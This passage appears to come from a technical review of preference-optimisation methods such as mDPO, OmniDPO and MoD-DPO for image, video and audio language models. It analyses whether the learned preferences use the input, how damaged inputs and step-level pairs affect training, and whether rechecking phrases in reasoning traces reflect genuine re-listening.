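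The cause of the new bias toward one answer is unclear, because the chosen answers to VaPR's yes-or-no questions are split equally between "yes" and "no". To measure perception separately from this bias, a developer could adjust each model's threshold until it answers "yes" to half the questions, then compare accuracy before and after training.

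## Whether the preference depends on the image or the sound

A model may learn to prefer the chosen answer without using the clip, even when the rejected answer is false, believable and similarly worded. This happens when the rejected answer is also less common. Suppose a dog barks in a street recording, the question is which animal is audible, and the chosen answer is "a dog". The model can reject "a goat" from general knowledge, because that answer would be wrong for almost any street recording. "A cat" is a better rejected answer because it would be right for some other street recordings. The training data should also include one of those recordings, with "a cat" chosen and "a dog" rejected, or the model could learn to favour "a dog" regardless of the sound.

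*PEA-DPO* (2026) separates these two ways of learning. If $m$ is the image or recording and $x$ is now the question alone, the model's preference splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi(y_l\mid m,x)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{text alone}} + \underbrace{\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)}_{\text{added by the input}}, \qquad \ell(y)=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid m,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

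DPO raises the sum, and its loss is the same whichever part grows.

The more often the chosen answer is the usual one, the less the model gains by using the image or sound. Suppose the model first learns all it can from the text and gives every pair the same margin. The calculation is then the same as for reversed labels, except that pairs with unusual chosen answers replace the pairs with reversed labels.

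| Pairs in which the usual answer is chosen | Loss reachable from text alone | Average weight left on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.10 |
| 99.5% | 0.031 | 0.01 |

Text-only reward models picked POVID's chosen answers 99.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the pairs keep about a fiftieth of their initial weight in training, so little signal remains for learning from the image.

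### The same answer with two images

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, were the first to show clearly that DPO can neglect the image. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter image model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from zero to six.

The images therefore added nothing measurable to the training, although the trained model may still have used images when answering. MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so it could miss a small benefit. The result fits the blind test, in which text-only reward models were right 85% of the time on VLFeedback, the source of the pairs.

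The remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w\mid m_w) - h_\theta(y_w\mid m_l)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w\mid m_w) - \delta\big).$$

Here $h_\theta(y \mid m)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss with $m$ as the image, $m_w$ is the original image, and $m_l$ is a damaged copy. The image term compares the same answer under both images, so differences in wording cannot lower its loss. The anchor pushes the chosen answer's reward above $\delta$. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero, which discourages the answer from becoming less probable than it is under the reference model.

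The damaged copy is a random crop of less than 20% of the picture. That figure seems to refer to the part kept, because the paper describes the result as lacking visual information. The table shows what each term contributed for Bunny.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
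| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, questions that contain a false claim about the picture. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, the score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. On another test, the mDPO model mentioned 67.4% of the objects present, against 74.1% for DPO, so it may invent fewer objects partly because it says less.

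*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) both object to the mathematics of the image term. The constant $Z$ cancels in ordinary DPO, but here it differs for each image, so the exact margin also includes $\beta \ln Z(m_w,x) - \beta \ln Z(m_l,x)$. Methods like mDPO treat this difference as zero.

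The omission changes the size of each pair's training update but not its direction. If the omitted term were 1, the pair would start with a weight of 0.5 when it should start with 0.27. This could waste training on the wrong pairs, but mDPO's results suggest that the method can work without the correction.

Ordinary DPO with opposite pairs, like those for the dog and the cat, also avoids the problem. The constants cancel because the input stays the same within each comparison, and no preference learned from text alone can satisfy both pairs.

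### Video with sound

In a video, the model can also guess the sound from the picture. *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the mDPO idea to this case. An audio model first describes the soundtrack in text. An image model then writes the chosen answer from the video and this description, and the rejected answer from the video alone. Two further terms compare the chosen answer given the intact input with the same answer given input with noise added to the video or the sound.

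They tested Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about sounds that the picture might suggest and objects that the sound might suggest. The table adds d′, a standard measure calculated here from the published scores. It estimates how well a model separates questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no", regardless of any bias towards either answer. A model that guesses scores zero.

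| Training | Sounds: accuracy (%) | Sounds: d′ | Objects: accuracy (%) | Objects: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 1.90 | 74.1 | 1.45 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 1.39 | 71.7 | 1.22 |
| OmniDPO | 77.5 | 1.89 | 84.4 | 2.09 |

Accuracy rose by about ten points on both questions about sounds and questions about objects, but the two gains differ in kind. The untrained model answered "yes" to 81% of the questions about sounds, although "yes" was right for only half. OmniDPO reduced that share to 67% and left d′ unchanged, so a weaker bias toward "yes" could account for the whole gain. The added terms may still have helped, because ordinary DPO lowered d′ on these questions. On questions about objects, d′ rose substantially, which suggests that the model used the video better.

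The two noise terms also have to be used together. On CMM, another test of this kind, using only the video term reduced the share of correct "no" answers on audio-language questions from 78.0% to 63.0%. Using both terms raised it to 83.5%.

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, argue that noise is the wrong kind of damage, because a noisy soundtrack still broadly matches its video. They replace the soundtrack with one from another clip. Suppose the video shows cows on a hill and the new soundtrack contains a man speaking. They make two kinds of pair:

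- **Attribution pairs** ask the model to describe what it hears. The chosen answer describes the man's voice, and the rejected one describes the cows.
- **Sensitivity pairs** use one caption of the original clip, covering both sight and sound. The model should find it more probable with the original soundtrack than with the new one.

Without the swap, a model could infer much of the correct audio caption from the picture, and attribution pairs made from unaltered clips gave the lowest accuracy of the attribution pairs compared. Even with the swap, a model can still use the text as a shortcut, because "a man speaks" suits a request to describe sounds better than "cows climb a hill", whatever the clip contains.

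Sensitivity pairs remove that shortcut because both sides have the same text. But the cows are still in the video after the swap, so part of the caption is still true, and the loss makes the whole caption less probable. When Baid and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, accuracy on questions about the picture fell below its starting level. They attribute this to overcorrection towards audio, but penalizing true visual statements may also have contributed.

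They combined both kinds with pairs made by the OmniDPO method and trained only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model. Accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sounds rose from 74.0% to 79.9%, compared with 78.4% for their own version of OmniDPO. Here d′ also rose, from 1.44 to 1.68, so the gain did not come only from saying "yes" less often. On clips with swapped soundtracks, the model's audio descriptions also became much closer to the reference captions, with the CIDEr score rising from 13.1 to 30.6. Some of that gain could come from learning the style of audio captions.

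Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, want an answer about the picture to change when they damage the video and to stay the same when they damage the sound. For a question about the picture, their margin is

$$\tau\,\Delta_\theta(a,v) - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}(a,v) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\,\Delta(a',v) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\,\Delta(a,v').$$

Each $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Here $a$ is the sound, $v$ is the video, and $a'$ and $v'$ are damaged copies of them. The factor $\tau$ is the sum of the three β values. For questions about sound, $a$ and $v$ swap roles.

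Chaubey and colleagues block gradients from the damaged inputs, so the last two terms only change how much weight each pair gets. If the model still ranks the answers correctly when the video is damaged, the margin is larger and the pair gets less weight. Li, Wen and colleagues' method similarly gives less weight to pairs that a text-only model can rank.

A fuller version also penalises answers that are likely from the text alone. In the printed formula, this penalty depends only on the frozen reference model and is outside the logistic function, so its gradient is zero. The training code presumably differs from the formula, because adding the penalty reportedly improved results.

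With the full method, Qwen2.5-Omni's average accuracy on AVHBench rose from 72.1% to 80.4%. For questions about the picture, damaging the video lowered the log-likelihood of the right answer by 1.50 before training and 2.48 after, while damaging the sound lowered it by 1.09 before and only 0.25 after. These changes are more direct evidence than accuracy that the answers had come to depend on the right input.

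### Recordings without video

In October 2026, Cosgrove and colleagues applied mDPO to Qwen2-Audio, an audio model without video. They damaged clips in five ways: removing the sound, reversing it, adding noise, masking stretches of time and masking bands of frequency. On multiple-choice questions, leaving out the comparison between intact and damaged audio reduced validation accuracy from 71.4% to 68.9%, and leaving out the anchor reduced it to 64.0%.

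The anchor had the larger effect, but it only makes the correct letter more probable for the intact clip, much as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would. The team did not train a model with SFT alone, so much of the rise from 56.0% could have come from SFT's ordinary benefit. Removing the comparison lowered the score by 2.5 points, which is the best estimate of what it added.

The kind of damage made little difference to test accuracy, which stayed between 66.6% and 67.4% for all five kinds. A mixture of three kinds reached 70.0% but also tripled the training set.

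### What damage can teach by mistake

A model can lower the loss on the image term, or its audio equivalent, by detecting the damage. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen answer's log-ratio by 10 on damaged inputs but doesn't change it on intact ones. The margin becomes 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, yet the model gives the same answers to intact clips as before. The anchor does not prevent this, because it applies only to the intact input.

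Obvious damage makes this shortcut easier. Wang and colleagues found that 40.7% of Bunny's responses contained invented objects after training with random replacement images, compared with 27.0% after training with the crop. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, saw the same pattern with video: when the altered clip differed greatly from the original, the loss fell quickly but the model hardly improved.

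A subtler change brings the opposite risk, that the answer may still be right. Ding and colleagues give the example of asking where a metal container is in a reversed video. The container is on a wooden surface whichever way the video runs, so training penalises a correct answer. In their experiments, using a clip from elsewhere in the same video reduced hallucination most, with a gain of 3.5 points, but lowered scores on general video tests by 1.1 points.

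An experiment with shuffled frames from 3,000 videos confirmed the cause. General performance fell when the questions were a random mix, but not when they were all about order or motion.

Their remedy is to make two altered clips for each question and give more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. This raised the gain on a hallucination test from 2.6 to 5.3 points and turned a loss on general tests into a gain of 1.2 points. Weighting the clips equally already gave gains of 4.6 and 0.4 points on the same tests, so much of the benefit came from using two clips. If the model ignores the video, the weights stay nearly equal because neither clip changes its output much.

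Chen and colleagues defend training on damaged inputs even when the answer may still be true, arguing that a model with less information "should be less sure". That is reasonable when the answer is "Yes, a dog is barking" and noise covers the bark, but not when the answer is "No" and the developer removes the sound, because "No" is then certain to be correct.

In Audio mDPO, Cosgrove and colleagues also trained on yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs in a recording. Of the ways they damaged the audio, reversing it worked best, raising accuracy from 55.6% to 83.0%. A reversed recording contains the same events, so most of the right answers stay right. This makes reversal the least suitable kind of damage, so its success suggests that most of the gain came from the other parts of the loss.

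Damage to the input can also be too weak to have much effect. When Chaubey and colleagues added noise in 10 steps, the average accuracy was 72.7%, barely above the untrained model's 72.1%. With 500 steps it was 80.4%. Replacing the input with a random real one gave 79.0%.

Real replacements have no noise for the model to detect, but the model could learn to notice that a video's sound and picture do not belong together. Baid and colleagues found that sensitivity pairs worked better when the new soundtrack was similar to the original. This may be partly because a similar soundtrack makes the mismatch harder to spot.

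### Answering with the audio removed

Kim and colleagues trained on prompted errors without any such added terms, so their model is a useful test of what ordinary DPO pairs teach. They ran two tests with the audio removed, then again with random noise in its place. For this comparison they also re-ran the starting model, which scored 74.6% on MMAU test-mini instead of the published 71.5%.

| Input | MMAU, before | MMAU, after | MMAR, before | MMAR, after |
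|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real audio | 74.6 | 78.2 | 57.9 | 63.7 |
| No audio | 48.4 | 58.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Noise | 49.2 | 48.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| Real audio minus no audio | 26.2 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 24.4 |

On MMAU, training raised accuracy by 10.3 points without audio and only 3.6 points with it, so the audio's contribution fell from 26.2 to 19.5 points. On MMAR, the audio's contribution rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.4 points.

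A simple difference is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because a model that answers more questions correctly without audio has fewer left to gain. Dividing the audio's contribution by the share of questions the model got wrong without audio adjusts for this. By that measure, the contribution fell from 51% to 47% on MMAU and rose from 36% to 40% on MMAR. The changes are still in opposite directions, and neither is large.

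Kim and colleagues conclude that both reasoning and grounding improved. They attribute the higher scores without audio to better reasoning about the text. Their evidence for better grounding is that the trained model scored lower with noise than with no audio, by 9.8 points on MMAU and 7.9 points on MMAR, while the starting model scored slightly higher with noise on both. They infer that the trained model relies on the sound, so corrupted sound misleads it.

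The higher scores without audio could also come from better guessing. For example, after training on pairs like the one with the violin trace, a model could choose "drums" without hearing anything. Whether that counts as reasoning or guessing, it does not help when another instrument carries the beat. If many of the training pairs could be learned from the text, we would expect a rise like the 10.3 points measured without any audio.

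The noise result is good evidence that the trained model responds to whatever sound it receives, but weaker evidence that training improved its interpretation of real sounds. The training traces describe sounds before giving an answer, so even without that improvement, the model could describe events in the noise and then follow that description to a wrong option.

The test also can't separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT, because it compares the starting model with one that had gone through SFT and then DPO. The SFT stage used 1.16 million traces and also updated the audio encoder, and the better guessing could come entirely from that stage. Running the SFT-only model on the same silent and noisy questions would show which stage was responsible. A stronger test of listening would replace each clip with a real recording for which another option is correct, and check whether the model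 changes its answer to match.

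## Which part of a reasoning trace the preference rewards

A preference label covers a whole reasoning trace, but the mistake may be in only one part of it. The model may have misidentified a sound, drawn a bad inference or only picked the wrong answer at the end.

Suppose a woman is talking while a kettle whistles, and the question is where she is. Here are two invented traces.

| Part | Chosen trace | Rejected trace |
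|---|---|---|
| Perception | A kettle whistles. | A train whistles. |
| General knowledge | Kettles are usually in kitchens. | Trains whistle at stations. |
| Answer | She is in a kitchen. | She is at a station. |

The rejected trace makes its only mistake in the first step, where it mishears a sound as a train whistle. Inferring a station from a train whistle is reasonable. But the DPO gradient weights every step's log-probability equally, so training discourages that inference along with the mishearing.

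The model can even lower the loss without correcting the mishearing. Suppose β is 0.2 and the chosen trace keeps its original probability. Both of these hypothetical models then have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313.

| Change in log-probability of the rejected trace | "A train whistles" | "Trains whistle at stations" | "She is at a station" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | −5 |

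Model A is now 148 times less likely to mistake the kettle for a train. Model B makes that mistake as often as before, but it now rarely draws the natural conclusion that the recording is from a station. If it used to answer "station" 90% of the time after mentioning a train, it now does so about 0.6% of the time, which would make it wrong about recordings of real stations.

A varied dataset reduces this harm. If other pairs include real trains, the inference from trains to stations also appears in chosen traces, and the opposing updates partly cancel. This does not settle whether the model learns more from the trace or from the answer.

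### Separate objectives for the trace and the answer

Kong and colleagues found that pairs differing only in the answer worked about as well as full ones. They also measured how training with OPA-DPO, which fine-tunes a model on corrected responses before applying DPO, affected each part of a response. The preference for the chosen text grew faster in the answer than in the trace. After training, invented objects were still more common in the traces than in the answers.

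Errors in a trace matter because they can spread to the answer. In the same experiments, answers contained no invented objects when the trace contained none. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly found that clean traces were almost always followed by clean answers, and most flawed traces by flawed answers. These results don't prove that repairing the trace would repair the answer, because an easy image could make both clean.

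The remedy that Kong and colleagues propose is a second loss, which compares the same correct answer after two different traces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $a_w$ is the correct answer, $c_w$ a good trace and $c_l$ a bad one. In the kettle example, this loss makes "kitchen" more likely after the kettle trace and less likely after the train trace. The total loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus 0.1 times this one.

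The new loss makes the answer depend more on the trace, but it doesn't make the bad trace $c_l$ less likely, because $c_l$ appears only as context. The model still has to learn to recognise the kettle through ordinary DPO.

To find good traces, the method has the model explore up to three continuations at each step, and a second model scores the finished traces for logic, correctness and agreement with the image. To make bad ones, it deletes from one of the model's traces the 20% of words most strongly linked to the image by the model's attention, a measure of how much each word draws on each part of the input. The resulting text has holes in it, so a model could recognise it without looking at the picture, and it need not contain any false statement.

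The table shows the percentage of 300 image descriptions that mentioned an absent object.

| Model | Before training | OPA-DPO | DPO with the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

These are large reductions, but the last two columns differ in their training pairs as well as in the loss. An ablation gives better evidence for the effect of the loss, since removing the loss did more harm than removing either the search for good traces or the deletion of words. Some of the reduction came from describing less. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the share of objects present that R1-Onevision mentioned fell from 63.7% to 59.5% after training.

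Fang and colleagues instead apply one DPO loss to the trace alone and another to the trace and answer together. For a model that changed only its answer, like Model B, the joint loss would fall to 0.313 but the trace loss would stay at its starting value of 0.693, so training would still push the model to correct the mishearing.

The model in training writes the chosen traces, and a larger image model corrects their factual errors with as few changes as possible. Each chosen trace is paired with three rejected traces from the model in training: one written normally, one written with 30% of the image masked, and one written when told to add plausible details that the image doesn't support. It is unusual for the model in training to write a prompted negative like the third.

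For the model Orsta-R1, they report results with each loss removed.

| Training | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Sentences with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning stage only | 39.7 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training without the joint loss | 39.7 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training without the trace loss | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training with both | 35.3 | 26.3 |

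Without the joint loss, preference training added nothing to fine-tuning. The trace loss helped only in combination, where it added 2 points, or six descriptions out of 300. The two papers' scores can't be compared directly, because MM-Eureka starts at 34.0% in one and 44.0% in the other.

### Pairs that diverge at one sentence

A developer can also assign credit more precisely by changing the pairs instead of the loss. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of texts that share an opening, which cancels out of the loss, and then diverge at a single sentence, accurate in one text and false in the other. In the kettle example, the pair would contain only "A kettle whistles" and "A train whistles", so training would not include the inference about stations.

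To find such errors, they mask an object in a photograph, such as a boat on a waterfront, and have the model describe the result ten times. They keep the image if at least five descriptions still mention the masked object. The model then writes the preferred and rejected sentences in each pair, and an object detector checks which objects are really there.

Before training, 52.7% of descriptions by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 mentioned at least one object that was not in the image. Training on pairs of whole descriptions reduced this to 12.5%, and training on pairs of single sentences reduced it to 4.0%. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that sentence pairs worked better because a whole rejected description mixes true and false statements, which makes the training signal less clear. They also suggest that the sentence method makes the data more varied by yielding several pairs per image.

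Variety alone could explain much of the difference. With two prompts per image instead of three, the sentence method's result worsened from 4.0% to 7.2%. The method's advantage was also smaller on AMBER, where 35.5% of responses contained a hallucination before training, compared with 16.9% after training with whole descriptions and 13.5% with sentences.

Descriptions suit this method because a detector can check each sentence separately. It can't check a reasoning step such as "so she is probably at a station" this way, because the step names no sound and its truth depends on the sentences before it. *Sherlock* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning about images by keeping the steps before the first mistake and applying the preference from the first mistake onward. This works well for late mistakes, but in the kettle example the first step is wrong, so the preference would again cover the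 whole trace.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains text models on preferences between individual steps. In a second stage, the model learns to flag a wrong step and write a replacement. The paper treats learning to avoid a mistake and learning to repair one as separate goals, whereas the audio data of Kim and colleagues combines them in one round of DPO.

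### Three types of pair for audio

Kim and colleagues use 20,000 pairs of each of these types:

| Type | Chosen trace | Rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect | A short correct trace | A short incorrect trace |
| Extended over incorrect | A short correct trace, then a recheck | A short incorrect trace |
| Corrected over uncorrected | A short incorrect trace, then a recheck that corrects it | The same incorrect trace |

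The incorrect traces are prompted negatives. A text-only reasoning model writes the rechecks from the clip's description, continuing from a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me listen again". Another text model discards rechecks that end in a wrong answer or use invalid reasoning.

In the first two types, the traces can differ throughout, so the label doesn't identify which steps made one trace better. The third type has the same limit as the correction pairs of Liao and colleagues, because neither teaches the model to avoid an error that both traces share. If both traces contain the mishearing "A train whistles", the model learns to follow it with "Let me listen again" rather than "She is at a station", but the mishearing itself cancels out of the comparison.

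The SFT loss that Kim and colleagues add to DPO may even make the mistake more likely, because it raises the probability of the whole chosen trace, and chosen traces of the third type open with the error. They don't mention excluding that opening from the loss. If they included it, a third of the pairs trained the model to mishear first and then correct itself.

A simple remedy would be to apply the SFT loss only to the recheck. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) uses a related idea in reinforcement learning, masking parts of responses so that training in self-correction doesn't conflict with training in direct reasoning.

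The table shows the accuracy of the models that Kim and colleagues trained. "Main SFT" means fine-tuning on short correct traces and their extensions.

| Training | MMAU test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on short correct traces only | 73.9 | 59.9 | 63.7 |
| Main SFT | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Main SFT with corrected traces added | 75.8 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| Main SFT, then DPO with all three types | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
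| Main SFT, then DPO without the third type | 78.3 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| Main SFT, then DPO with a fourth type added | 78.4 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Main SFT, then DPO with all three types, then GRPO | 78.7 | 64.9 | 65.3 |

Adding corrected traces to SFT was harmful, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in telling wrong intermediate steps from right ones. Without those traces, however, the model rechecked its work less often and wrote shorter responses. Moving the traces to DPO increased both rechecking and accuracy.

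Removing the third type gave a more surprising result. The first two types contrast right traces with wrong ones, yet they didn't raise accuracy over SFT on MMAR, and they lowered it by 0.6 points on MMSU. They did account for the whole gain on MMAU. The total number of pairs stayed the same, so a smaller dataset doesn't explain the difference.

With the third type included, the model correctly answered 15 more of the 1,000 MMAR questions and about 80 more of the 5,000 MMSU questions. The MMSU difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but each score comes from one training run.

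Liao and colleagues also used the fourth type of pair, in which the preferred answer is a short correct trace and the rejected answer is an extended version of the same trace. Training on these pairs lowered accuracy on MMAR and MMSU. Discouraging unnecessary rechecks may also have discouraged useful ones, because the model can't predict which rechecks will help.

The final round of GRPO, on 8,000 questions, used an even coarser signal, because every token in a response shared one score based almost entirely on the final answer. Accuracy rose on MMAU and MMAR but fell by 0.7 points on MMSU.

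### Whether the model really listens again

The third type of pair could help by teaching the model to check its perception or by teaching it to write more before answering, and the pairs don't show which. In the second and third types, the chosen trace is always longer and contains a phrase such as "Wait", which a short incorrect trace would rarely include. Someone who picked the trace with such a phrase, and guessed in the remaining third of the pairs, would identify the chosen trace about 83% of the time without hearing the audio.

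The model encodes the audio once, and the resulting vectors stay available while it writes. Writing "Let me listen again" doesn't replay the clip, so a recheck can add information about the sound only if the model uses those vectors better the second time.

One printed response answers a question about which amusement park ride is in a recording. The trained model first reports screams, splashing water and a boat engine, and chooses the log flume. After "Let me listen more carefully", it reports metallic clanking, rules out water and a boat engine, and chooses the roller coaster. It also mentions an "enclosed environment described", although it had received no description. That wording probably comes from the training traces, which a text model wrote from descriptions. The roller coaster is the correct answer, but the model's claims about the sound during the recheck may also come partly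 from imitating those traces.

Kim and colleagues looked for such changes in 1,132 responses to MMAU and MMAR questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify the answer the model had settled on before the first rechecking phrase, then compared it with the final answer.

| Before the phrase | Final answer | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 668 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 309 |
| Wrong | Right | 99 |
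| Right | Wrong | 56 |

Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.8%. The model corrected 24% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Switching at random among four options would have made about five times as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, so the rechecks clearly contain useful reasoning. That reasoning need not involve the sound, though, since rereading the wording of the options could also correct some answers.

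*First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of rechecks in text mathematics only confirmed an existing answer, and that usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The audio model's rate of 8.7% is much higher, but the two studies count differently. *First Try Matters* counts every recheck, while the audio study compares the answer before the first recheck with the final answer.

The audio model also rechecked more often on hard questions, whereas the mathematics models rechecked more often on easy ones. The SFT-only model got 58.9% of the MMAR questions it rechecked right, against 67.2% of those it did not recheck. On MMAU the figures were 72.6% and 81.4%.

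These scores give a rough baseline of about 66% for the SFT-only model on the rechecked questions, if those questions came equally from the two tests. The DPO model got 64% right with its first answers and 68% with its final answers. About half of the apparent gain from rechecking may therefore make up for weaker first answers, as we would expect if training had encouraged mistaken openings.

A model can say it is rechecking an image without doing so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested 15 models by swapping the image after they had reasoned about it, keeping the reasoning, and prompting them to reflect. Phrases such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" raised attention to the image only slightly, too little for the models to detect the change reliably. An explicit user instruction to look again raised it much more.

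Training can make a model attend more to the image after it writes a phrase about checking it. In *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025), a model trained for visual reflection paid much more attention to the image after writing "Let's check the image again". *Reflect to Inform* (2026) reports a similar rise in its own model, but also finds that a model can imitate the format of a reflection without using the image. Attention is only indirect evidence, because a model can attend to an image and still misread it.

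For audio, a researcher could let the model write its first trace about the kettle, then swap the clip for a recording of a train and have the model continue from "Let me listen again."

### Rejected traces that also recheck

Changing the training pairs could separate actual checking from text that only looks like checking. Both traces in a pair would include a recheck of similar length that begins with the same phrase, but only one recheck would reach a correct conclusion.

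| Shared opening | Chosen ending | Rejected ending |
|---|---|---|
| "A train whistles. Let me listen again." | The sound is a kettle, so she is in a kitchen. | The sound is a train, so she is at a station. |
| "A kettle whistles. Let me listen again." | The sound is a kettle, so she is in a kitchen. | The sound is a train, so she is at a station. |

The phrase is now part of the shared opening, so its gradients cancel, and the model can't use the phrase or the length of the trace to tell which answer is correct. The first row trains the model to correct a mistake, and the second trains it not to abandon a right answer, which was the fault in the 56 spoiled responses. Using both rows also keeps the model from learning to always reverse its first judgement. The endings would need to vary across clips so that "kettle" is not always correct, and any added SFT loss should exclude the shared opening.

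Suitable rejected traces may already exist. Kim and colleagues had 654,000 questions but kept only 441,000 corrected traces and 505,000 extensions of correct ones. Their filter removed rechecks that ended in a wrong answer, used faulty reasoning, or had serious formatting errors. Some of these discarded traces could serve as rejected answers if somebody checked a sample against the audio.

The experiment would compare a model trained on these pairs with one trained on the original three types, using the same number of pairs and several runs of each. The original gains on MMAR and MMSU should shrink if they came from longer responses and stock phrases. If they came from better use of the sound, the new model should keep them, correct more than 99 answers for every 56 it makes wrong, and change its answer more often when the clip changes.
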